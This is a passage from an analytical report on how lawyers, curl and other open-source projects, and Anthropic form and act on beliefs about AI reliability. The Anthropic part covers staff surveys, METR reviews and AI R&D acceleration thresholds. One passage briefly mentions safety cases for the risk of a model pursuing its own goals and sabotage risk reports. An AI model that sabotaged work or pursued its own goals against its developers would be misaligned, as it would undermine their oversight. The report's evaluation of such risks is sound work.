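Comparisons between lawyers have the same problem. In 114 cases examined by Stanford CIS, the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Such lawyers may check less carefully or use cheaper tools, or they may file more of the documents in which this kind of mistake is discovered. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many AI-assisted filings these lawyers and those at larger firms make.

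Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That may well be true, but it is also a judgement without a denominator.

### Did beliefs change what lawyers used?

Lawyers' statements to courts are the most direct evidence that a belief about reliability led someone to use a tool. One lawyer, quoted by LLRX, said, "I was hesitant to use AI because of the horror stories". The lawyer began drafting with a product from Eve, a legal AI company, after attending presentations where the company gave assurances that it had safeguards to minimise hallucinations. Another party told a court that it had relied on Lexis+ AI because of the tool's reputation and LexisNexis's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The lawyer had to pay $3,500.

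These two statements link a belief to a decision and then to a penalty, which none of the medical studies above does. But lawyers facing punishment have good reason to blame the vendor. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 partly because she had not been forthcoming about how she used AI. The two statements also show only how a company's promises affected individual buyers, not how a shared norm among lawyers affected the profession.

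The horror stories don't seem to have kept lawyers away from AI for long. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Some institutions have restricted it, though, and Berkeley Law now bars AI for most coursework. Use might have grown faster without the stories. Some lawyers who avoid AI may also be doing worse research than they could. The Vals AI results make this plausible, but nobody has compared the outcomes of similar cases whose lawyers did and didn't use AI.

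## How do software projects turn beliefs about AI into rules?

Unlike doctors and lawyers, who often decide individually whether to trust an AI tool, open-source software projects have to decide as a group, because strangers send them code and bug reports that maintainers must check. Many projects have adopted rules about AI since 2024. They usually publish their reasons, so we can see which beliefs led to which rules.

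The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on most phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the project's experience with AI in blog posts and weekly emails.

### False reports at curl

In 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit). It paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine problems. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning false reports generated with AI. Only about 5% of all reports were genuine vulnerabilities.

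That 5% covers reports by people as well, so it doesn't measure how accurate AI was. About three quarters of the reports were neither obvious AI slop nor genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had written some of these too, but couldn't tell.

Three or four members of the security team worked on each report, often for half an hour each and sometimes for much longer. At half an hour each, a report took about 1.75 hours of the team's time. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team spent about 35 hours reviewing reports per genuine vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

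People who submitted reports had little reason to be careful. The average reward was about $1,100, so a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11 on average, and producing one with a chatbot took only a few minutes.

Stenberg tried several remedies, according to a report on one of his talks by the Linux news site LWN. He asked people submitting reports to declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl closed the bounty.

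### AI tools that found real flaws

AI also began finding real flaws in curl while the problem of AI slop reports was at its worst. According to Stenberg's blog, the first accurate AI-assisted report came from Google's Big Sleep team in August 2025. The next month, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The curl team made about 50 fixes as a result. Some of the other items were false alarms, but many were real issues that the team considered too minor to fix.

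The two trends could appear in the same week. In his weekly email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg reported that two of the week's six security reports were clearly slop. Yet AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to announce.

Stenberg concluded that one AI is not necessarily like another. Someone who saw only the slop might have decided that AI couldn't find security flaws, and someone who saw only Rogers's list might have trusted every AI report. The accuracy of the reports also depends on the person using the tool. If a tool flags 100 places in the code and ten contain real flaws, someone who forwards all 100 will be right 10% of the time. A skilled researcher who first tries to trigger each problem might discard 80 of the 90 false alarms and one real flaw. Nine of the remaining 19 reports, or 47%, would be right.

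### An empty list is not a clean bill of health

The choice of tool made a clear difference in the summer of 2026. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Anthropic's Mythos model could find no more problems in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then scanned the code and sent 29 reports. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the company's work led to six CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Fort works for AISLE and has a product to sell, but Stenberg himself reported that the other two tools had nothing left to show.

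Three weeks later, Anthropic itself reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which it had found with a new service called OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026) explains in *A UAF turned RCE* that curl could keep using memory after releasing it. In rare conditions, a malicious server could fill that memory and run its own code on the user's computer. A Mythos scan in May had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so it missed this flaw unless the flaw entered the code after May.

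### Better reports, more work

In March 2026, curl went back to receiving reports through the website HackerOne after a period of using GitHub. By April, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and a larger share of the rest described real bugs.

Ending the bounty may have driven away careless reporters, but AI models were also improving. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. This suggests that better tools, or better use of them, explain much of the change, since ending curl's bounty would hardly have affected those projects.

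In October, Stenberg complained in *ignore the slop* (2026) that many users still believed invented reports were flooding curl, although such reports had practically disappeared in the spring. When some told him to ignore anything made with AI, he replied that this would betray curl's users, because the AI-assisted reports were typically accurate. The project had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, and all of them had involved AI to some extent.

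Accurate reports still take time to check. By about mid-2026, curl was receiving more than one a day. If each still took 1.75 hours, seven reports a week would take about 12 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the two a week in early 2025. The team also had far more genuine flaws to fix. It published 24 vulnerabilities with its October release, according to Stenberg's email of 16 October.

The project's newer rules therefore deal mainly with workload:

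- It closed its HackerOne form for part of the summer, until 3 August, so that maintainers could rest.
- Since 26 October, it has handled reports of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that more people would help, but acknowledged that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit these flaws.
- Contributors may have only two proposed code changes open at once. The limit applies whether or not they use AI.

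### Was the scanner right 11% or 91% of the time?

The curl project joined the OSS Scanner programme because Anthropic had found the serious flaw. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the maintainers judged them.

| Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, January to early July 2025 | About 5% | About 20% AI slop |
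| All reports, spring 2026 | 15–16% | More ordinary bugs than before |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

Of OSS Scanner's reports, 91% identified a real problem and 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that the scanner labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

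The percentages in the table don't form a trend. By November, curl had deliberately raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some findings that it classed as ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Earlier tools had also found many of the easier flaws. The numbers are also small. In one November week, curl confirmed none of eight new reports, which would happen by chance about 39% of the time even if 11% of reports were valid.

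One of the 45 findings described a problem backwards, and making the suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding reported.

### AI-written code

These figures are about security reports, and there is less evidence about AI-written code. In the METR study described earlier, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed automated tests, but the study's newest model dates from 2025.

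In October 2026, Stenberg reported a steep rise in code changes made with AI's help. He found their quality uneven and suspected that some contributors didn't understand what they had submitted. By 5 December, he was calling the arrival of so many new helpers "great", although reviews took more of his time. The project was on course to accept code from more people than in any previous year, and he credited AI with giving many of them help and confidence.

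We can't determine how often maintainers accept AI-written code from a record number of contributors. We would also need to count rejected changes and reliably identify which changes involved AI. People at curl still review every contribution and also use AI review tools. Stenberg finds human reviews much better overall, but the tools often spot another problem or two after the humans have finished.

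### Four projects, four rules

The Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI contributions early, by a unanimous council vote on 14 April 2024 (Górny, 2024, *AI policy approved*). Michał Górny, who proposed the ban, gave three reasons: AI companies had trained their models on copyrighted work, the models produced plausible nonsense, and the industry wasted energy and harmed workers. He accepted that a careful person might get useful help from AI, but didn't think Gentoo could rely on every contributor to be careful.

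NetBSD, an operating system, followed a month later by barring its developers from adding AI-generated code without written approval from the project's core team. The rule appears in NetBSD's guidelines under "tainted code", which covers code the project may have no right to distribute. It is about licences, not how often the code works.

LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool as long as they read and check everything before asking anyone else to review it. They must label substantial AI-generated content, and they may not use AI on tasks set aside for beginners, because those tasks are meant for learning. LLVM's AI policy also bans agents that act without human approval. The project adopted the policy after an increase in "nuisance contributions" during 2025. Its main stated reason is to protect reviewers' time, and under its "golden rule"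 LLVM should gain more from a contribution than it loses in hours spent checking it.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules also require the person who submits a patch to review all AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for that code. Every kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code, and an AI agent may not add this line. The rules grew out of a meeting of maintainers in late 2025, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

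| Project | Rule | Reliability | Copyright | Reviewers' workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Ban | One of three reasons | One of three reasons | Not a stated reason |
| NetBSD | Ban unless the core team approves | Not a stated reason | The reason | Not a stated reason |
| LLVM | Allowed with human review and labels | Contributor must check quality | Contributor's responsibility | Main reason |
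| Linux kernel | Allowed with human review and a label | Submitter must review all code | Submitter certifies the right to contribute | Not stated in the rule |

Debian's developers voted against an LLM ban in August 2026 and left disclosure voluntary (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). A month earlier, members of Codeberg, a non-profit site that hosts open-source projects, had voted to stop hosting software that is "mostly" AI-generated (Sneddon, 2026, *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*). On 2 December 2026, the online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 30 projects with bans. The catalogue relies partly on readers' suggestions, so its total can't be used to estimate what share of projects ban AI.

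A ban may also express values. In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, Petridis (2026) argues that the point of such policies is to shape social norms. Someone who holds that view could support a ban even if AI code contained no mistakes.

### Can labels show how reliable AI code is?

If developers labelled every AI-assisted change, a project could count how many of those changes later caused bugs and compare them with the rest. The kernel's original rule would have made this easier, because its "Assisted-by" label named both the tool and the model version.

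In July 2026, Brauner (*coding-assistants*, 2026) proposed shortening the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and provided little useful information. In the same discussion, another developer noted that at least one maintainer removed the labels before accepting patches. By September, a kernel developer's copy of the rules used the shorter label.

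Nobody could compare models using the shorter label. Even the full label would give a poor count if some people omitted or removed it. The experience with curl's declaration form suggests people are especially likely to hide AI use when they expect it to count against them. Contributors who label their work honestly may also check it more carefully, so labelled changes could look better than AI code in general.

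### Do the rules keep up?

Whether better models make a rule out of date depends on the reason for the rule. Gentoo's complaint about plausible nonsense was about the tools of early 2024, and curl's experience suggests that at least part of it is no longer true. But under Gentoo's policy, the council can revisit the ban if someone makes a case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns, and a perfectly accurate model would remove only the quality concern.

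NetBSD's rule doesn't depend on how accurate AI models are, so better benchmark scores aren't a reason to change it. LLVM's rule can stay the same as models improve, because reviewers judge whether each contribution is worth their time. But reviewers still need up-to-date beliefs about AI to apply it well. A reviewer who assumes that all AI code is bad could reject useful work even though the policy is sensible.

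LLVM's policy also shows how experience and research spread between projects. It lists among its influences a proposal from the Fedora project, a Python developer's post about slop security reports, and METR's trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial and the early complaints about slop describe older tools, but LLVM's requirement that people check their work doesn't depend on AI slowing developers down or usually being wrong.

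### Too strict or too lax?

If curl had banned AI-assisted security reports and people had obeyed, it would have lost almost all of its recent reports, including the one about the serious memory flaw, because every recent report involved AI. The ban wouldn't have stopped attackers from using the same kinds of tool. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found critical vulnerabilities in widely used browsers and operating systems.

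It's hard to say how much harm the missed flaws would have done. Stenberg thought an attack through the memory flaw was unlikely to succeed, since it required several rare conditions and would more likely just crash the program. Many other AI findings involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Someone might also have found the important flaws later without AI.

A rule that is too lax wastes maintainers' time and may let in bad code. LLVM's golden rule can be written as a condition for reading a report:

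chance that the report is valid × hours saved by a valid report > hours needed to check it

Suppose that checking a report takes 1.75 hours and that learning about a typical flaw early saves 20 hours. Reading reports then saves time overall if more than about 9% of them are valid. Under these assumptions, reading curl's reports lost time on average in 2025, when 5% were valid, but saved time in spring 2026, when 15% were. If one flaw in 50 would take 5,000 hours to clean up, however, learning about a flaw early saves about 120 hours on average, and reading reports saved time even in 2025.

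This calculation leaves out the limit on maintainers' time. A team with ten hours a week can check only five such reports, however valuable the sixth might be. On 5 December, the curl project had 19 vulnerabilities ready to announce and had just received 25 more findings from OSS Scanner, all of low severity. The maintainers decided not to look at those findings until after the next release.

A project can also refuse AI-written code but still fix security flaws that AI finds. The photo manager Immich asks people not to submit AI-generated code changes, but it was among the projects that told Stenberg they were receiving better AI-assisted security reports.

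## What happens when AI companies use staff opinion as safety evidence?

Some AI companies also write their own safety policies with thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which the company must take extra precautions or explain the risks in more detail. One threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, because if each model helps to build the next one much faster, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

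To tell whether it has reached this kind of threshold, a company has to estimate how much its models help its own researchers. Anthropic has done this partly by asking its staff. They are a practitioner community too, but their opinion of a model can affect which precautions the company takes with it.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic reports staff surveys in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, it surveyed seven researchers, and none thought the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher. One estimated that the model roughly doubled their productivity, and five others estimated gains of 15% to 40%.

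In November, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported another staff survey, with fewer than 20 respondents. Their median estimate was that AI doubled their productivity, but the mean was more than a tripling, so some must have claimed far larger gains.

Anthropic relied more on its staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The company had to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Benchmarks could no longer settle this because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the limits the company had set on short tasks, so it relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with the harness it had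 or would soon have. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The same system card reports that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify if it had a powerful enough harness. They may have been right, since an experimental harness more than doubled the model's performance on one automated test. Two employees could therefore agree about the model but answer differently because they imagined different software around it.

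METR notes in a comparison of such surveys that the system card for Claude Mythos, a later model, included a Slack poll of 130 people.

### Five of the 16 first gave a different answer

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the Opus 4.6 survey in more detail. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

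Eleven people chose that answer. Anthropic then messaged the other five to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. METR then updated the review, assuming Anthropic would correct the wording.

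Even 16 clear answers of "unlikely" would have been hard to interpret, because the respondents would have given the same answer whether they all thought there was a 45% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a researcher or a 1% chance. A company would presumably want to prepare for a 45% chance but could reasonably ignore a 1% chance.

The sample was also small. If the 16 had been a random sample of staff, five of them answering differently would be consistent with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all staff doing so.

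Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. In the table with the key question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could nudge people toward answers that made the model look less capable.

The follow-up messages could have had a similar effect, because Anthropic sent them only to people whose answers implied more risk. If someone had chosen "unlikely" after misreading the question, nobody would have corrected the mistake. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was more worried about groupthink and professional pressure, although he didn't expect the model to be dangerous.

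METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the company's report alone. Outside evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a key field. That record of use didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model.

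A wrong answer might also have mattered less than the survey's prominence suggests. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, it would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid depending on such subjective judgements.

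### Twelve times faster at what?

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average estimate was about 12 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which saw the polls, treated them as very loose evidence.

Even if that number were right, it wouldn't mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on a researcher's own work and half waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the researcher's part 12 times faster, it takes about four hours instead of 50. The whole project then takes about 54 hours, so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

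Staff may also overestimate how much AI speeds them up because of the tasks they have in mind. METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys thought about how long their current tasks would have taken without AI. Speedups estimated this way can far exceed the increase in the value of people's work, as they did in METR's worker survey.

Polling more people doesn't remove an error they all share. If all 130 people overestimate their speed by half, their average estimate will also be too high by half. In a Slack poll, people can usually see how colleagues have already voted, and some may copy them, as in an information cascade.

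These errors can push a safety decision in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Inflated estimates of speed would make a company conclude too early that it had reached a threshold, while a survey that encourages staff to rule out a capability could make it notice too late.

### Why ask staff at all?

Employees use models that outsiders can't, often for weeks before release, and their work is longer and messier than a benchmark task. This experience matters most once a model has passed the available tests. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the five unexpected answers were a warning that the model might be getting close to the threshold, even if Anthropic was right that the model hadn't crossed it.

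Staff can also explain why a change happened. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for Anthropic's faster progress. METR would not have learned of both explanations from records of computing power or test scores.

METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap and cover many kinds of work, even though developers in its own trial misjudged their speed. Controlled trials are expensive and may become more so as tasks take longer to do without AI.

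But employees don't see everything their tools do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own researchers, reports that by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. If they read only part of it, their opinions may not account for errors in the rest. Anthropic's employees also both build the models and use them heavily, so the certainty trough doesn't clearly predict whether they should be more or less confident than outsiders.

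### Estimating speed from records

Company records avoid some of these problems. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better than asking people to remember how they used to work. But the method still measures only output, and people may have adopted a tool just when they had more work for it.

In July 2026, METR (2026) showed how much depends on the step from output to research progress. It used a standard formula from economics:

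researcher speedup = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has risen, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, the speedup is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes AI doesn't speed up any other part of their work. Other versions of the calculation gave 2.3 to 2.9.

METR warned that new code may not be equivalent to old code, for example because AI writes more verbosely. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is four times instead of eight, and the estimated speedup falls from 2.8 to 2, even when the lines are counted correctly.

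### Was Anthropic's August report too cautious?

By August 2026 Anthropic was comparing its progress with a different threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the company's public position in its new Risk Report, which was that Claude wrote most of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, and that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

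METR read a private version, which was worded less confidently. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. An estimated speedup of 1.97 times is consistent with Anthropic's public statement that research was not yet twice as fast. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, and a reader who saw only "not yet" could easily have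 thought the threshold was far away.

### What METR found with internal data

METR's review was part of a larger investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and METR interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

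Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of their evidence was an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

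METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Its tentative, subjective estimate was that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the question. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. Whether that reaches the threshold depends on how the policy defines the baseline, since researchers were already using AI during the earlier period.

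Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though METR has less reason than Anthropic to want a particular answer.

Sceptical outsiders' estimates had not been especially accurate either. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *My picture of the present in AI*, which gives another outside estimate, put the gain in engineering productivity at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and later at 1.6.

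| What the estimate describes | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's speed at their own work | About 12 times | Slack polls, October 2026 |
| Researchers' speed | 2.3 to 2.9 times | Assumed rise in code output |
| Engineering productivity | About 1.6 times | An outsider's judgement |
| Pace of model improvement | About 2 times | Internal data and interviews |

Since the numbers describe different things, the 12 doesn't show that staff were wrong by a factor of six. The 12 would be a mistake only if someone used it to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. News reports can also omit such distinctions. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR's finding as a general doubling of speed in a year, without mentioning that it applied to well-specified tasks.

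### The threshold and the forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. In an earlier version, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

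The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm this, because a company can expect to double its pace without having done so yet. A test of today's models can't show that Anthropic's forecast is wrong, either. Basing a decision on expected progress makes sense if waiting for proof would leave too little time to prepare. But outsiders can judge the forecast later only if Anthropic says what pace it expected and by when.

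### How to ask better questions

METR has made several proposals for staff surveys, some in its review of the Opus 4.6 survey and others based on its own survey of technical workers:

- Let people give any percentage, or at least offer an answer such as "less than 1%".
- Use neutral wording that doesn't suggest which capabilities the company expects to rule out.
- Ask more people, and report how long they used the model and what access they had.
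- Ask about the value of people's work instead of their speed.
- Ask managers or productivity researchers about employees in general, since they may give less biased answers than people judging themselves.

METR would also like to survey the same people repeatedly, to compare what they expected with what they later report. This would show whether their answers are consistent, but people could consistently overestimate. In METR's worker survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence and suggests that a future survey give answers real consequences by taking some respondents' AI away for a month.

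Other companies could ask their staff the same questions. METR has piloted risk assessments with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and wants to repeat its worker survey inside major AI companies. If staff at two companies gave very different answers, researchers could rule out question wording as the reason. They would still need records of each company's progress to tell whose staff were more accurate.

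METR also recommends tracking measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how efficiently a company's training methods use computing power. A company that kept both kinds of evidence could check how accurate its staff's past estimates were and weight their next estimates accordingly.
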